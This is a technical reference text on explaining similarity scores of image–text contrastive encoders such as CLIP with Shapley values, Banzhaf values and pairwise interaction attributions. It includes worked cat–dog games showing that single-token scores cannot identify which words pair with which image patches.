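# Shapley values and pairwise interactions as explanations of image–text models

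## Contrastive encoders and the score to be explained

A contrastive encoder, also called a dual encoder, is a machine-learning model that measures how well a text fits an image. It converts the image into one vector (an ordered list of numbers) and the text into another, compares the two vectors, and returns a single number, the similarity score. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021. SigLIP and SigLIP-2 are later Google models of the same kind. People use contrastive encoders to search image collections and sort images into categories they choose, and developers build them into larger systems for conversing about images.

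If CLIP gives a photograph and a caption a high score, the score does not show which words and which parts of the picture were responsible. Most explanation methods give each word and each image region one number, its share of the score. A common way to compute the shares is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Other methods also give a number to each pair, for instance the word "dog" and one region of the photograph. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli et al., 2024) computes these numbers from the model's gradients, that is, from its response to very small changes in the input. *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik et al., 2025) introduces FIxLIP, a method that computes them by hiding parts of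 the input and recording how the score changes.

### From two inputs to one number

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. The model consists of two separate networks, one for images and one for text. Each ends in a linear map that brings its output to a common length, so that the two resulting vectors, the embeddings, lie in the same space. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

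$$s(x,t) = \frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(t)\|}$$

$x$ is the image, $t$ is the caption, and $f(x)$ and $g(t)$ are their embeddings. The numerator multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes the score depend only on their directions.

The cosine can range from −1 to 1, but real scores fall in a much narrower band. The dataset in *A Computational Approach to Visual Metonymy* (2026) contains images that hint at a concept without depicting it. Most of them score between 20 and 25 against the concept's name, with the cosine multiplied by 100, while literal depictions score near 30. A cosine of 0.30 therefore indicates a good match. CLIP's code also multiplies the cosine by a constant of about 100, learned in training, and Baniecki and colleagues explain this scaled score. The constant differs between models (about 117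 for SigLIP and 112 for SigLIP-2), so raw contributions from two models are not directly comparable.

During training, the encoders receive a batch of $N$ matched image–caption pairs (32,768 in CLIP's case), and the loss function rewards a high cosine for those pairs and a low one for the $N^2 - N$ mismatched pairings in the batch. The loss compares only whole images with whole captions, so the encoders learn any link between a particular word and a particular region without direct supervision.

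The two networks also work independently, so the image embedding is the same whatever the caption, and the two inputs meet only in the final multiplication. Every term in the score is therefore a product of something from the image and something from the text. Moeller and colleagues conclude that the prediction depends on interactions between the inputs and not on individual features of either. This is a good reason to expect that pairs of words and image regions matter, but it does not identify which pairs. The terms are products of embedding coordinates, and each coordinate can depend on the whole image or the whole caption, so relating the score to particular words and regions takes further work.

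### Patches and words as tokens

An explanation assigns numbers to units of the input, and the encoders supply these units. Many CLIP models use a vision transformer as the image encoder. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design, which cuts the image into square patches of fixed size and treats them as a language model treats words. An image of $H \times W$ pixels gives $HW/P^2$ patches of $P \times P$ pixels. The network adds to each patch a position embedding, a vector that marks where the patch belongs in the image.

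The number at the end of a model's name is the patch size in pixels. CLIP ViT-B/32 splits a 224 × 224 pixel image into 32 × 32 pixel patches, giving a 7 × 7 grid of 49 patches. ViT-B/16 has a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. The finer grid allows a more detailed explanation, but there are four times as many patches to account for. On the coarser grid, one patch covers about 2% of the image, enough for a small animal's head or a short printed word.

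CLIP's tokenizer lowercases the caption and splits it using a vocabulary of 49,152 word pieces. A common word is usually one piece, but rare words are split into several, sometimes awkwardly. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "saddle embolus", a type of blood clot, which becomes "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". The tokenizer also adds start and end markers, and CLIP takes the caption's embedding from the network's output at the end marker.

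Both kinds of unit are called tokens. The caption "cat and dog" has three text tokens, excluding the markers, and an image on the 7 × 7 grid has 49, so there are 52 tokens to explain.

### Explaining one score by hiding tokens

Explaining a score means accounting for one output of the model, for one image and one caption, which is a narrower task than describing how CLIP works in general. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) calls the narrow task local interpretability and the general one global. It also shows that 26 existing explanation methods all work by removing features from the input and observing how the output changes. According to its analysis, designing such a method requires choosing how to remove features, which output to observe, and how to summarize the results in a readable form. For contrastive encoders, the output to observe is the similarity score.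 The choice between single tokens and pairs is a choice about how to summarize the results, but it depends on how features are removed, which is not a neutral step.

The removal step, called masking, replaces a token with an uninformative stand-in, the baseline. A word can simply be left out of a sentence, but a region removed from an image must be filled with something, and the choice of filling can affect the result. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small squares in photographs and gave them to ResNet-50, an older convolutional image classifier. Its predictions shifted towards classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", apparently because of the pattern of black squares. They then produced explanations of the classifier with eight different baseline colours, and the regions rated most important agreed across colours hardly better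 than random choices would. A vision transformer can avoid this problem because it accepts a set of patches and can run with some of them missing. In the same tests, a transformer with the unwanted patches dropped mostly still made sensible predictions.

Baniecki and colleagues work with transformers but keep hidden patches in the sequence. They set each hidden patch to zero after normalisation, the preprocessing step that subtracts an average colour from the image, so the patch becomes a flat, neutral tone. For text they use the attention mask, which marks visible tokens with 1 and hidden tokens with 0 so that the network ignores the hidden ones. They leave the beginning, end and padding markers unchanged. Words can also be deleted or replaced with a special token for unknown words. Moeller and colleagues, whose gradient method also needs a baseline, use a black image and a row of padding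 tokens. No choice is obviously correct, and every explanation depends on the choice made.

With a way of hiding tokens in place, the object that all the masking methods study is easy to define. Let $S$ be a set of tokens that stay visible, and let $x_S$ and $t_S$ be the image and the caption with every token outside $S$ masked. The game is the function

$$v(S) = s(x_S, t_S)$$

which gives the similarity score for every possible set of visible tokens. The name comes from cooperative game theory, where $v(S)$ is the payoff that a group of players $S$ can secure together. Here the players are the tokens and the payoff is the score. With everything visible, $v$ is the original score. With everything hidden, it is the score of a blank image against an empty caption, which need not be zero.

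The game contains everything that masking can reveal about the score, but it has too many values to read directly. For "cat and dog" on the coarse grid, there are $2^{52}$, or about 4.5 quadrillion. A practical method evaluates a sample of them and summarises the pattern in far fewer numbers. The sampled inputs can also be unrealistic. A picture with most of its patches blank is unlike anything in the training data, and a caption with "sad" visible and "dle" hidden is meaningless, as Rymarski and colleagues point out.

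### Main effects and interactions

In an example with invented scores on the scale of 100, a photograph shows a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and its caption is "cat and dog". The blank image and empty caption score 15. Revealing only a patch with the cat's face raises the score to 16, revealing only the word "cat" raises it to 17, and revealing both raises it to 24. The patch alone adds 1 and the word alone adds 2, but together they add 9.

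The 1 and the 2 are main effects: what a token contributes by itself, apart from its combinations with other tokens. The remaining 6 belongs to neither the patch nor the word. It is their interaction, and because it joins a patch to a word it is a cross-modal one. The word "cat" and a patch of the dog would have a cross-modal interaction too, probably close to zero or negative. (Real methods do not stop at a single comparison like this one; they combine many, with different sets of other tokens visible.)

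Two tokens in the same image or the same caption can also interact, and "intra-modal" here always refers to these interactions. If a cat is recognisable only when the patch with its ears and the patch with its whiskers are both visible, the interaction between the patches is positive. If either patch is enough, the second adds little and the interaction is negative. The words "cat" and "dog" can interact in the same way. Moeller and colleagues instead use "intra-modal" for comparing one image with another image or one text with another text.

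A patch can have a main effect even though every term in the score multiplies something from the image by something from the text. This is because the empty caption used as a baseline still has an embedding, and the patch can turn the image embedding towards or away from the caption's embedding. The main effect therefore depends partly on the choice of baseline.

Main effects and interactions can also have opposite signs. Baniecki and colleagues show an image of an elephant and a small white bird with a caption that mentions both. FIxLIP links the word "elephant" to the patches containing the elephant, and the words "white" and "bird" to the one patch containing the bird. But the main effect of "bird" is negative, so removing the word might raise the score. A method that assigns "bird" a single number has to combine its positive interaction with the correct patch and its negative main effect.

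### What is at stake in scoring pairs

For "cat and dog", a single-token explanation consists of 52 numbers. Scoring every pair adds 1,326 more, of which 147 join a word to a patch. The rest of this report examines what the 52 numbers leave out, and what the pairwise numbers add for the extra computation. A map that highlights both animals and both words is equally compatible with a model that matches each word to the right animal and one that swaps them. The pairwise numbers could distinguish these cases, provided they describe the model accurately, which needs to be tested.

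The difference matters most when a model gets the right answer in the wrong way. In one example from Baniecki and colleagues, the caption contains the word "doll", and the strongest interaction joins that word to an image patch containing the printed word "dollar". They write that one could say the model is "right for the wrong reasons". A single-token explanation might well mark both the word and the patch as important, but it could not connect them, so a reader would naturally assume that "doll" was important because the image showed a doll.

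Independent evidence suggests that contrastive encoders rely heavily on printed text. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, gave CLIP and SigLIP-2 a version of the Stroop test from psychology, in which a colour's name is printed in a different colour. On the 90 conflicting images, CLIP matched the correct word about 98% of the time but the correct ink colour only about 20% of the time. SigLIP-2, the newer model, reached 100% on the word and 5–6% on the ink. When the researchers scrambled the letters into a nonsense word, CLIP chose the right ink colour in about 78% of cases, so it can register the colour when no readable word competes with it. The test used complete colour words and does not show that a fragment such as the "doll" in "dollar" has the same effect, but it makes the example look much less like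 an anomaly. Misleading text also causes errors outside such controlled images. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark of 99 vision–language models in which it lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

The same tendency could be dangerous in medicine. Rymarski and colleagues applied an extension of FIxLIP to BiomedCLIP, a contrastive encoder for biomedical images, and found that it often put more interaction weight on arrows and printed labels in a scan than on the disease they marked. Such a model may match scans to reports very well as long as someone has already marked the finding.

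## How Shapley values divide the score among single tokens

In the invented example above, the patch with the cat's face and the word "cat" together raise the score from 15 to 24. A single-token explanation must divide these 9 points between the patch and the word. The patch adds 1 point if it comes first, but 7 if the word is already visible (24 − 17). The word adds 2 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second (24 − 16). The Shapley value averages over both orders, since nothing favours one over the other, and gives 4 points to the patch and 5 to the word. Each token gets its main effect plus half of the 6-point interaction.

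### The formula and its axioms

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in 1953. For token $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ tokens, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the marginal contribution of token $i$, which is how much the score changes when $i$ joins the visible set $S$. The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the tokens in $S$ arrive before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the tokens before $i$ and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it. The sum is therefore the token's average marginal contribution over all orders.

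Each possible size of $S$, from 0 to $n-1$, has the same total weight, $1/n$. A token's effect on a completely blank input therefore counts as much as its effect on an input where every other token is visible.

This is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the values to add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, so they account for the whole gain over the blank input and count nothing twice. The blank input's 15 points are not assigned to any token. Symmetry requires equal values for two tokens that contribute equally to every set of other tokens, so a token cannot get a higher value just for being a word or for standing at the start of the caption. The dummy axiom gives zero to a token that never changes the score, so a patch of sky that makes no difference must stay blank on the map. Linearity requires the values to add when two games are added. Multiplying the cosine by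 100 therefore multiplies every token's value by 100, and the explanation of two models' average score is the average of their explanations.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, the framework that made Shapley values popular in machine learning. They derived the same formula from a slightly different set of properties. One of these, consistency, requires that a token's value not fall when the model changes so that the token's marginal contribution rises or stays the same in every context. They showed that any other method that explains the output as a sum of one number per feature must violate consistency or fail to match the model's output.

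This is a strong argument for the Shapley value among single-token methods, but it takes the game as given. The axioms cannot show whether a grey patch is a sensible stand-in for a missing one. They also split joint gains by convention. If two tokens raise the score only when both are present, symmetry requires equal shares, although nothing in the model determines how much of the gain is due to each.

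### The matched cat–dog game

In a slightly larger example with two concepts, the players are a cat patch, a dog patch and the words "cat" and "dog". The score is the number of matching patch–word pairs that are visible, so it is 2 when all four tokens are visible.

Suppose the tokens arrive in the order "dog", cat patch, "cat", dog patch. The first two add nothing. The word "cat" adds 1 because the cat patch is already there, and the dog patch adds 1 because the word "dog" is already there. A patch adds 1 if its word came before it and 0 otherwise. The word "cat" comes before the cat patch in 12 of the 24 possible orders, so the patch's Shapley value is 1/2.

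The formula gives the same answer. The cat patch contributes 1 to each set that contains the word "cat": one set of one token, two sets of two tokens and one set of three. Their weights are 1/12, 1/12 each, and 1/4:

$$\phi_{\text{cat patch}} = \frac{1}{12} + 2\cdot\frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The same reasoning applies to the other three players. Every token gets 1/2 and the four values sum to 2, as efficiency requires.

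No token in this game adds anything by itself, so none has a main effect, and each value of 1/2 is half of an interaction. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) proves a general version of this. A token's Shapley value is its main effect plus half of each of its pairwise interactions, under a definition of interaction that assigns the effects of larger groups to pairs. Shapley values therefore include interactions, but they split each one equally between its two tokens and don't show which tokens were paired, so different games can have exactly the same Shapley values.

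### Estimation from a sample of masks

The exact formula is infeasible to compute for an input of 52 tokens, and the simplest alternative is to sample orders. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) describes a procedure that draws orders at random and averages each token's marginal contribution over them. Revealing the 52 tokens one at a time in one order takes 53 evaluations of the score and yields one marginal contribution for every token. The random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

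Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP instead treats the problem as a regression. It approximates the game by an additive model, in which each visible token adds a fixed amount:

$$u(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i\in S}\beta_i$$

The method evaluates the score for a sample of masks and chooses the coefficients that minimise the weighted sum of squared errors, $\sum_S \mu(S)\,(u(S)-v(S))^2$. As *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains, different weights lead to different known solutions, and the best coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if the weights are

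$$\mu(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

This weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit must match the game exactly on both, which guarantees efficiency. In practice, the software imposes these two conditions directly and runs an ordinary weighted regression on the remaining sets. Each evaluation helps estimate all the coefficients, and Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needs fewer evaluations than sampling for similar accuracy.

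For the matched cat–dog game, the regression gives $\beta_0 = 0$ and a coefficient of 1/2 for each token. This additive model gives the correct gain for the full input, but it predicts a gain of 1 instead of 0 when only the cat patch and the word "dog" are visible.

The weights also determine how much unrealistic masked inputs count. With 52 tokens, the masks that leave one token visible have about 13 times the total weight of those that leave 26 visible. Nearly complete inputs, which are much more realistic, get the same high weight as these nearly blank ones.

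The Banzhaf value is a variant that weights all masks equally:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The Banzhaf value is also the solution to the regression above when every mask has the same weight. In the cat–dog game it agrees with the Shapley value, because four of the eight sets without the cat patch contain the word "cat", which makes the average contribution 1/2. The two values differ when groups of more than two tokens matter. If the score rises by 1 only when a patch and the words "white" and "bird" are all visible, each of the three has a Shapley value of 1/3, because each is added last in a third of the orders. Each has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, because only one of the four subsets of the other two contains both. The three Banzhaf values sum to 3/4 rather than the full gain of 1, so efficiency fails.

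In exchange, the Banzhaf value largely avoids nearly blank inputs, because most subsets of the 52 tokens contain about half of them, and roughly 95% contain between 19 and 33. But nearly complete inputs become just as rare. To address this, FIxLIP, by Baniecki and colleagues, lets the user set the probability $p$ that each token is visible. The plain Banzhaf value corresponds to $p = 0.5$.

### MM-SHAP and the balance between image and text

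*MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022), an early application of Shapley values to image–text models, aimed to measure how much a model relies on each of its two inputs, rather than on individual tokens. Models sometimes use only one. For example, a model that answers questions about pictures may reply "two" to any question that starts with "How many" because that was the most frequent answer in training.

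Researchers had usually tested for this by removing the image or the text and measuring the loss of accuracy. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that this fails when the task is to judge whether a caption fits. Given a picture of a dog and a caption about a cat, a good model classifies the pair as a mismatch. It gives the same answer when the picture is missing, so accuracy does not change and the picture appears irrelevant. Shapley values avoid this problem because they describe the model's output, whether or not it is correct.

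MM-SHAP computes a Shapley value for every word and patch together, then adds up the absolute values on each side. The text share is

$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{j\in T}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j\in T}|\phi_j| + \sum_{j\in I}|\phi_j|}$$

where $T$ is the set of text tokens and $I$ the set of image patches. The image share is the remainder. Parcalabescu and Frank set hidden patches to zero and replaced hidden words with a mask token. They also varied the patch size so that the image had about as many tokens as the caption, which meant 16 patches for most examples. For $p$ tokens they sampled $2p+1$ masks. With the average of about 40 tokens this is 81 masks, and CLIP took about three seconds per image–caption pair.

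CLIP was almost perfectly balanced between image and text. On 1,500 examples from MS COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, the text share was 50.3% for correct captions and 52.9% for random ones. It averaged 50.7% on VALSE, a benchmark in which the wrong caption differs from the right one by a word or phrase. Two models that mix image and text inside the network were less balanced. On the correct COCO captions, LXMERT had a text share of 35.5%, and four versions of ALBEF ranged from 57% to 64%. The shares had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points across examples, so CLIP's balance holds only on average.

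Parcalabescu and Frank expected this result, since CLIP processes image and text separately until the last step, but the Shapley rule also tends to produce it. In the matched cat–dog game the text share is exactly 50%, because the rule splits every patch–word interaction equally between the patch and the word. Any score made up entirely of such interactions also has a 50% text share, as long as positive and negative interactions do not cancel. A share near 50% is therefore expected if patch–word interactions dominate, but it does not show that CLIP combines the right patches and words. On VALSE, CLIP scored the right caption above the wrong one in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the type of error, while its text share stayed between 45% and 53%.

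Taking absolute values can also bias the share. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that sampling errors average out over a dataset. This is true of the signed values, but random error tends to inflate absolute values, which would push the share towards 50% when each side has a similar number of tokens. This bias cannot fully explain shares near 50%, because LXMERT's share was far from 50% under the same procedure.

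The signed values for single examples are more informative. In one example, the correct caption mentions a phone, and the altered caption replaces it with "keyboard". The word "keyboard" lowered the score in the version of ALBEF trained for image retrieval, as it should, but raised the score in CLIP.

Later work has extended the method to other kinds of model. A follow-up, *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024), applies it to models that generate text. It adds a measure, CC-SHAP, which compares the token contributions behind a model's answer with those behind the model's own explanation of that answer. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) computes the shares of audio and text, summing over every token the model generates. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) divides the output of video question-answering models among the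 frames, the question and the possible answers.

Other researchers treat each whole modality (one type of input, such as sound or text) as a player. In *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measure how much each modality reduces a model's prediction error. They attach an interval to each Shapley value because estimates from limited data can differ by chance.

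The exact calculation is easy with three modalities because they have only eight subsets. *Lluna* (2026), which concerns models that must cope with missing modalities, computes both Shapley values and pairwise interactions this way. On one task, subtitles had an average Shapley value of −0.007 nats (a unit of predictive accuracy), but their interactions with sound and with video were both positive, at about 0.029 nats. Even with only three players, a modality can look useless from its Shapley value and still be useful in combination with others.

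### Two faster rivals: GAME and Grad-ECLIP

Masking requires running the model many times, so other first-order methods compute an attribution map from the model's internal calculations instead. Two of these methods, GAME and Grad-ECLIP, are the baselines in later tests.

*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) describes GAME, a method that uses attention, the step in which each token in a transformer updates its vector with a weighted average of vectors from all the tokens. GAME multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. It then sets negative products to zero and averages over the layer's attention heads, the parallel copies of the attention step. This gives a matrix $\bar{A}$ for each layer. A second matrix, $R$, records how relevant each token is to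 each other token. It starts as the identity matrix because each token at first contains only its own information. Each layer then updates it by the rule $R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$, where multiplying by $R$ accounts for the information tokens received in earlier layers. The explanation is the row of $R$ for the token that supplies the embedding. In CLIP's text encoder this is the end marker, and in its image encoder it is the class token, an extra token that gathers information from the patches. Because GAME discards negative products, it cannot show that a token lowered the score.

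Grad-ECLIP also uses gradients, but it applies them to the content that attention passes on. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, start from the last attention layer of the image encoder, where each patch $i$ offers the class token a vector $v_i$, called its value. They calculate the gradient of the similarity score with respect to the layer's output for the class token. This gives a weight $w_c$ for each coordinate $c$, and the importance of patch $i$ is

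$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\ \lambda_i \sum_c w_c\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

The factor $\lambda_i$ reflects how well the patch's key matches the class token's query. Zhao and colleagues rescale these match scores to run from 0 to 1, because CLIP's own attention weights are close to zero for nearly all patches. For captions, they apply the same steps to the end marker and add up the results from the last eight layers. Like GAME, Grad-ECLIP keeps only positive contributions.

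Both methods are fast and need no baseline. On the same graphics card, Zhao and colleagues measured 0.02 seconds per image for each, against 6.2 seconds for RISE, which masks random parts of the image. But the two methods' numbers have no unit and do not add up to the score, whereas a Shapley value of 4 means 4 points of similarity above the blank input.

### Questions that suit a single-token map

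A first-order map is good at showing which parts of the input mattered, and how much. It can show whether a model used the object or the background, and a signed method such as the Shapley value can also show which words lowered the score. When the caption names only one thing, there is little doubt that the highlighted patches relate to it. Zhao and colleagues found that for a photograph of a banana and the text "banana", Grad-ECLIP mainly highlights the yellow areas, while for a pencil sketch it highlights the curved outline. This suggests that CLIP relies on colour when it is available and on shape otherwise.

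Maps are also useful for comparing models on the same input. Given a chest X-ray and a description of an abnormality, the original CLIP responded to the whole lobe of the lung and to the word "lobe", while a version further trained on X-rays responded to the abnormality itself.

Such maps may help people predict what CLIP will do. Zhao and colleagues asked 34 participants which of two captions CLIP would score higher for an image. The participants were right 67.6% of the time without Grad-ECLIP maps and 80.0% with them. The study used only ten images, and practice may explain part of the improvement because everyone did the round without maps first.

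A user can examine one word at a time by shortening the caption. In a picture of three toys, Grad-ECLIP highlights all three for the caption "toy", and only the matching toy when a colour is added. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the captions "cat" and "dog" would give two separate maps, but these maps explain the scores for those captions, not the score for "cat and dog". The encoder produces a different embedding for the full caption, and the link between "dog" and the dog patch may be weaker or absent with that caption.

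## Why one score per token cannot pair words with image regions

In the matched cat–dog game, the cat patch and the word "cat" together add 1 point, the dog patch and the word "dog" together add 1 point, and each of the four tokens has a Shapley value of 1/2. A model that matched each word with the wrong animal, or one that did not distinguish between the animals, would give the same four values.

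### Three games with the same Shapley values

Two more games with the same four players show this. In the swapped game, the cat patch adds a point only when "dog" is present, and the dog patch only when "cat" is present. In the undiscriminating game, each of the four patch–word pairs adds 1/2. This could describe a model that detects animals in the picture and in the caption but does not match particular patches with particular words.

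| Visible tokens | Matched | Swapped | Undiscriminating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat patch and "cat" | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Cat patch and "dog" | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Dog patch and "cat" | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Dog patch and "dog" | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| One patch and both words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both patches and one word | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four tokens | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Any set with no patches or no words scores 0 in all three games. The games differ only on the 4 of 16 possible sets in which exactly one patch and one word are visible.

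Exchanging the two words turns the matched game into the swapped game, so the Shapley values of the swapped game are also all 1/2. In the undiscriminating game, a patch adds 1/2 for each word that arrives before it. On average, one of the two words arrives before it, so the patch's Shapley value is again 1/2, and the same reasoning applies to the words. A saliency map would look the same for all three models.

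These three cases belong to a continuous range. If each correct pair earns $c$ points and each wrong pair earns $1-c$, every token has a Shapley value of 1/2 for any $c$. At $c = 1.5$, wrong pairs earn −1/2, so the model penalises mismatches, but the map stays the same.

A poor additive fit from KernelSHAP can show that interactions are present, but it cannot distinguish correct matching from reversed matching. In all three games, the fitted model predicts 1 for any set of one patch and one word. The squared errors on those four sets add up to 2 in the matched and swapped games and to 1 in the undiscriminating game. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) describes a related measure, the Shapley residual, which quantifies how far a game departs from what Shapley values can represent. The residual is also the same size in the matched and swapped games, because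 exchanging the labels of the two words turns one game into the other.

Other ways of averaging marginal contributions do not help. A semivalue is any weighted average of a token's marginal contributions in which the weights depend only on how many other tokens are visible. Shapley values, Banzhaf values, and weighted Banzhaf values for any visibility probability $p$ are all semivalues. Subtracting the swapped game from the matched one leaves a game in which correct pairs earn 1 and wrong pairs earn −1. Fried (2026), in *What Semivalues Cannot See*, uses this game, with abstract players, as an example in which every semivalue gives every player zero. Since semivalues are linear, none can distinguish the two original games. For example, each token's weighted Banzhaf value is $p$ in both games, so changing $p$ changes the numbers on the map but not the pattern.

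Fried traces the result that such games exist to papers from 1985 and 2003. They require at least four players, because with three, every pair's interaction can be worked out from each player's total over its pairs. Fried also proves that all semivalues together determine each player's total interaction within groups of each size, and nothing more. For 52 tokens, that is 2,653 numbers, while the game itself has about 4.5 quadrillion. The missing part contributes zero to every value, so the loss can't be detected from the output.

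Fried attributes the loss to anonymity, the requirement that a rule treat all players alike. Weighted Shapley values drop this requirement and divide each interaction in proportion to weights the user assigns to the players. If the cat patch has weight 2 and the other tokens have weight 1, the patch receives two-thirds of each interaction it is in. The value of "cat" then falls to 1/3 in the matched game, while "dog" stays at 1/2. In the swapped game "dog" falls to 1/3 instead, and in the undiscriminating game both words fall to 5/12. There is no good reason to favour one patch in a single map, however. The information about pairing comes from changing how the rule treats one token and observing which other values change.

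### How the loss grows with the number of concepts

The following count is this reference's own derivation. It assumes $k$ concepts, each with one patch and one word, and a score that consists only of patch–word interactions. There are no main effects, no intra-modal interactions and no effects of larger groups. The interactions form a $k \times k$ table, in which $w_{ij}$ is the interaction between patch $i$ and word $j$. The Shapley values are half of the row sums and half of the column sums:

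$$\phi_{\text{patch } i} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_{ij}, \qquad \phi_{\text{word } j} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_{ij}$$

This gives $2k$ values. The patch values and the word values have the same total, however, so the last value follows from the others and only $2k-1$ are independent. The table has $k^2$ entries, which leaves

$$k^2 - (2k-1) = (k-1)^2$$

quantities undetermined. One can choose a block of $k-1$ rows and $k-1$ columns freely, and the sums then fix the remaining row and column. The number of free quantities is 0 for one concept, 1 for two, 4 for three and 9 for four. For two concepts, with every Shapley value equal to 1/2, the free quantity is the number $c$ from above. With four concepts, more than half of the table is open.

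The equal payments in the cat–dog games make the ambiguity especially stark. If the cat pair earned 3 points and the dog pair 1, the Shapley values would be 3/2 for the cat patch and "cat", and 1/2 for the dog patch and "dog". A reader might reasonably pair the tokens by size. But the following table has the same row and column sums:

| | "cat" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat patch | 9/4 | 3/4 |
| Dog patch | 3/4 | 1/4 |

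In this model the word "dog" interacts three times as strongly with the cat patch as with the dog patch. Similar values on the map do not show that two tokens belong together.

With $m$ patches and $n$ words, the same argument leaves $(m-1)(n-1)$ quantities undetermined. For "cat and dog" on the 7 × 7 grid, this is 96 of the 147 patch–word interactions. Baniecki and colleagues give the example of a 14 × 14 grid and a 30-token caption, which has 5,880 patch–word pairs. Single-token values leave 5,655 of them undetermined. Relaxing the assumptions makes the problem worse, because main effects and intra-modal interactions add unknowns without adding equations.

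With only one word, the formula gives zero for any number of patches. This fits the observation that a map for a one-concept caption is usually easy to read. It also agrees with the experiment by Baniecki and colleagues, in which first-order methods got worse as the number of objects named in the caption rose from one to four.

### Where the interactions go

Shapley values do reflect interactions. In the matched game, each value of 1/2 is half of an interaction. The literature sometimes comes close to saying that Shapley values ignore interactions. For example, *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* states that they "do not account for interacting effects" when features combine in a non-linear way.

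Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, give the general rule. They break the game down into effects of single features, pairs, triples and so on, where each effect is what a group adds beyond all its smaller subgroups. Writing $a_i$, $a_{ij}$ and $a_{ijl}$ for these effects, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = a_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j} a_{ij} + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j<l} a_{ijl} + \cdots$$

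where the sums run over the other features. Each pair's effect is split in half, each triple's effect in thirds, and so on up to the effect of all the features together. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes the same uniform division for both synergy and redundancy. When two patches are redundant, each bears half of their negative interaction.

Bordt and von Luxburg point out that one cannot tell from the values alone whether a model relies on main effects or on complex interactions. For example, in a fourth game, each of the four tokens adds 1/2 whenever it is visible. The Shapley values are again all 1/2, although the tokens in this model do not interact.

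They also note that a feature can receive zero while taking part in several interactions of opposite sign. In the game that Fried uses, where correct pairs earn 1 and wrong pairs earn −1, every token receives zero this way. The cat patch interacts strongly with both words, but it has the same map value as a patch of empty sky. The four interactions also sum to zero, so the full input scores the same as the blank one and the all-zero map satisfies efficiency.

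Allowing one score per pair removes this ambiguity. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that, under suitable conditions on feature removal, pairwise Shapley explanations recover the components of a function that has no interactions among more than two features. All the games above satisfy this limit, so a pairwise explanation would return their tables exactly.

### The argument from the dot product

Moeller and colleagues argue for pairwise explanation because every term in the similarity score multiplies a value from the image by a value from the caption. They say a first-order method can only distribute the overall similarity over the image or over the caption, and cannot assess the interactions between the two.

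A simplified encoder shows what this involves. Suppose that the image embedding is the sum of one vector $f_i$ per patch, that the text embedding is the sum of one vector $g_j$ per word, and that masking a token removes its vector. Without the division by the embeddings' lengths, the score is

$$\Big(\sum_i f_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_j g_j\Big) = \sum_i \sum_j f_i \cdot g_j$$

This is a table of only patch–word interactions. Row $i$ sums to $f_i \cdot g(t)$, the dot product of the patch's vector with the embedding of the whole caption. An image map made with the full caption shows these row sums, and each patch's Shapley value is half its row sum. Because the encoder adds the word vectors together, a map computed from $g(t)$ alone cannot recover which words the patch matched. The count of $(m-1)(n-1)$ undetermined quantities applies exactly here.

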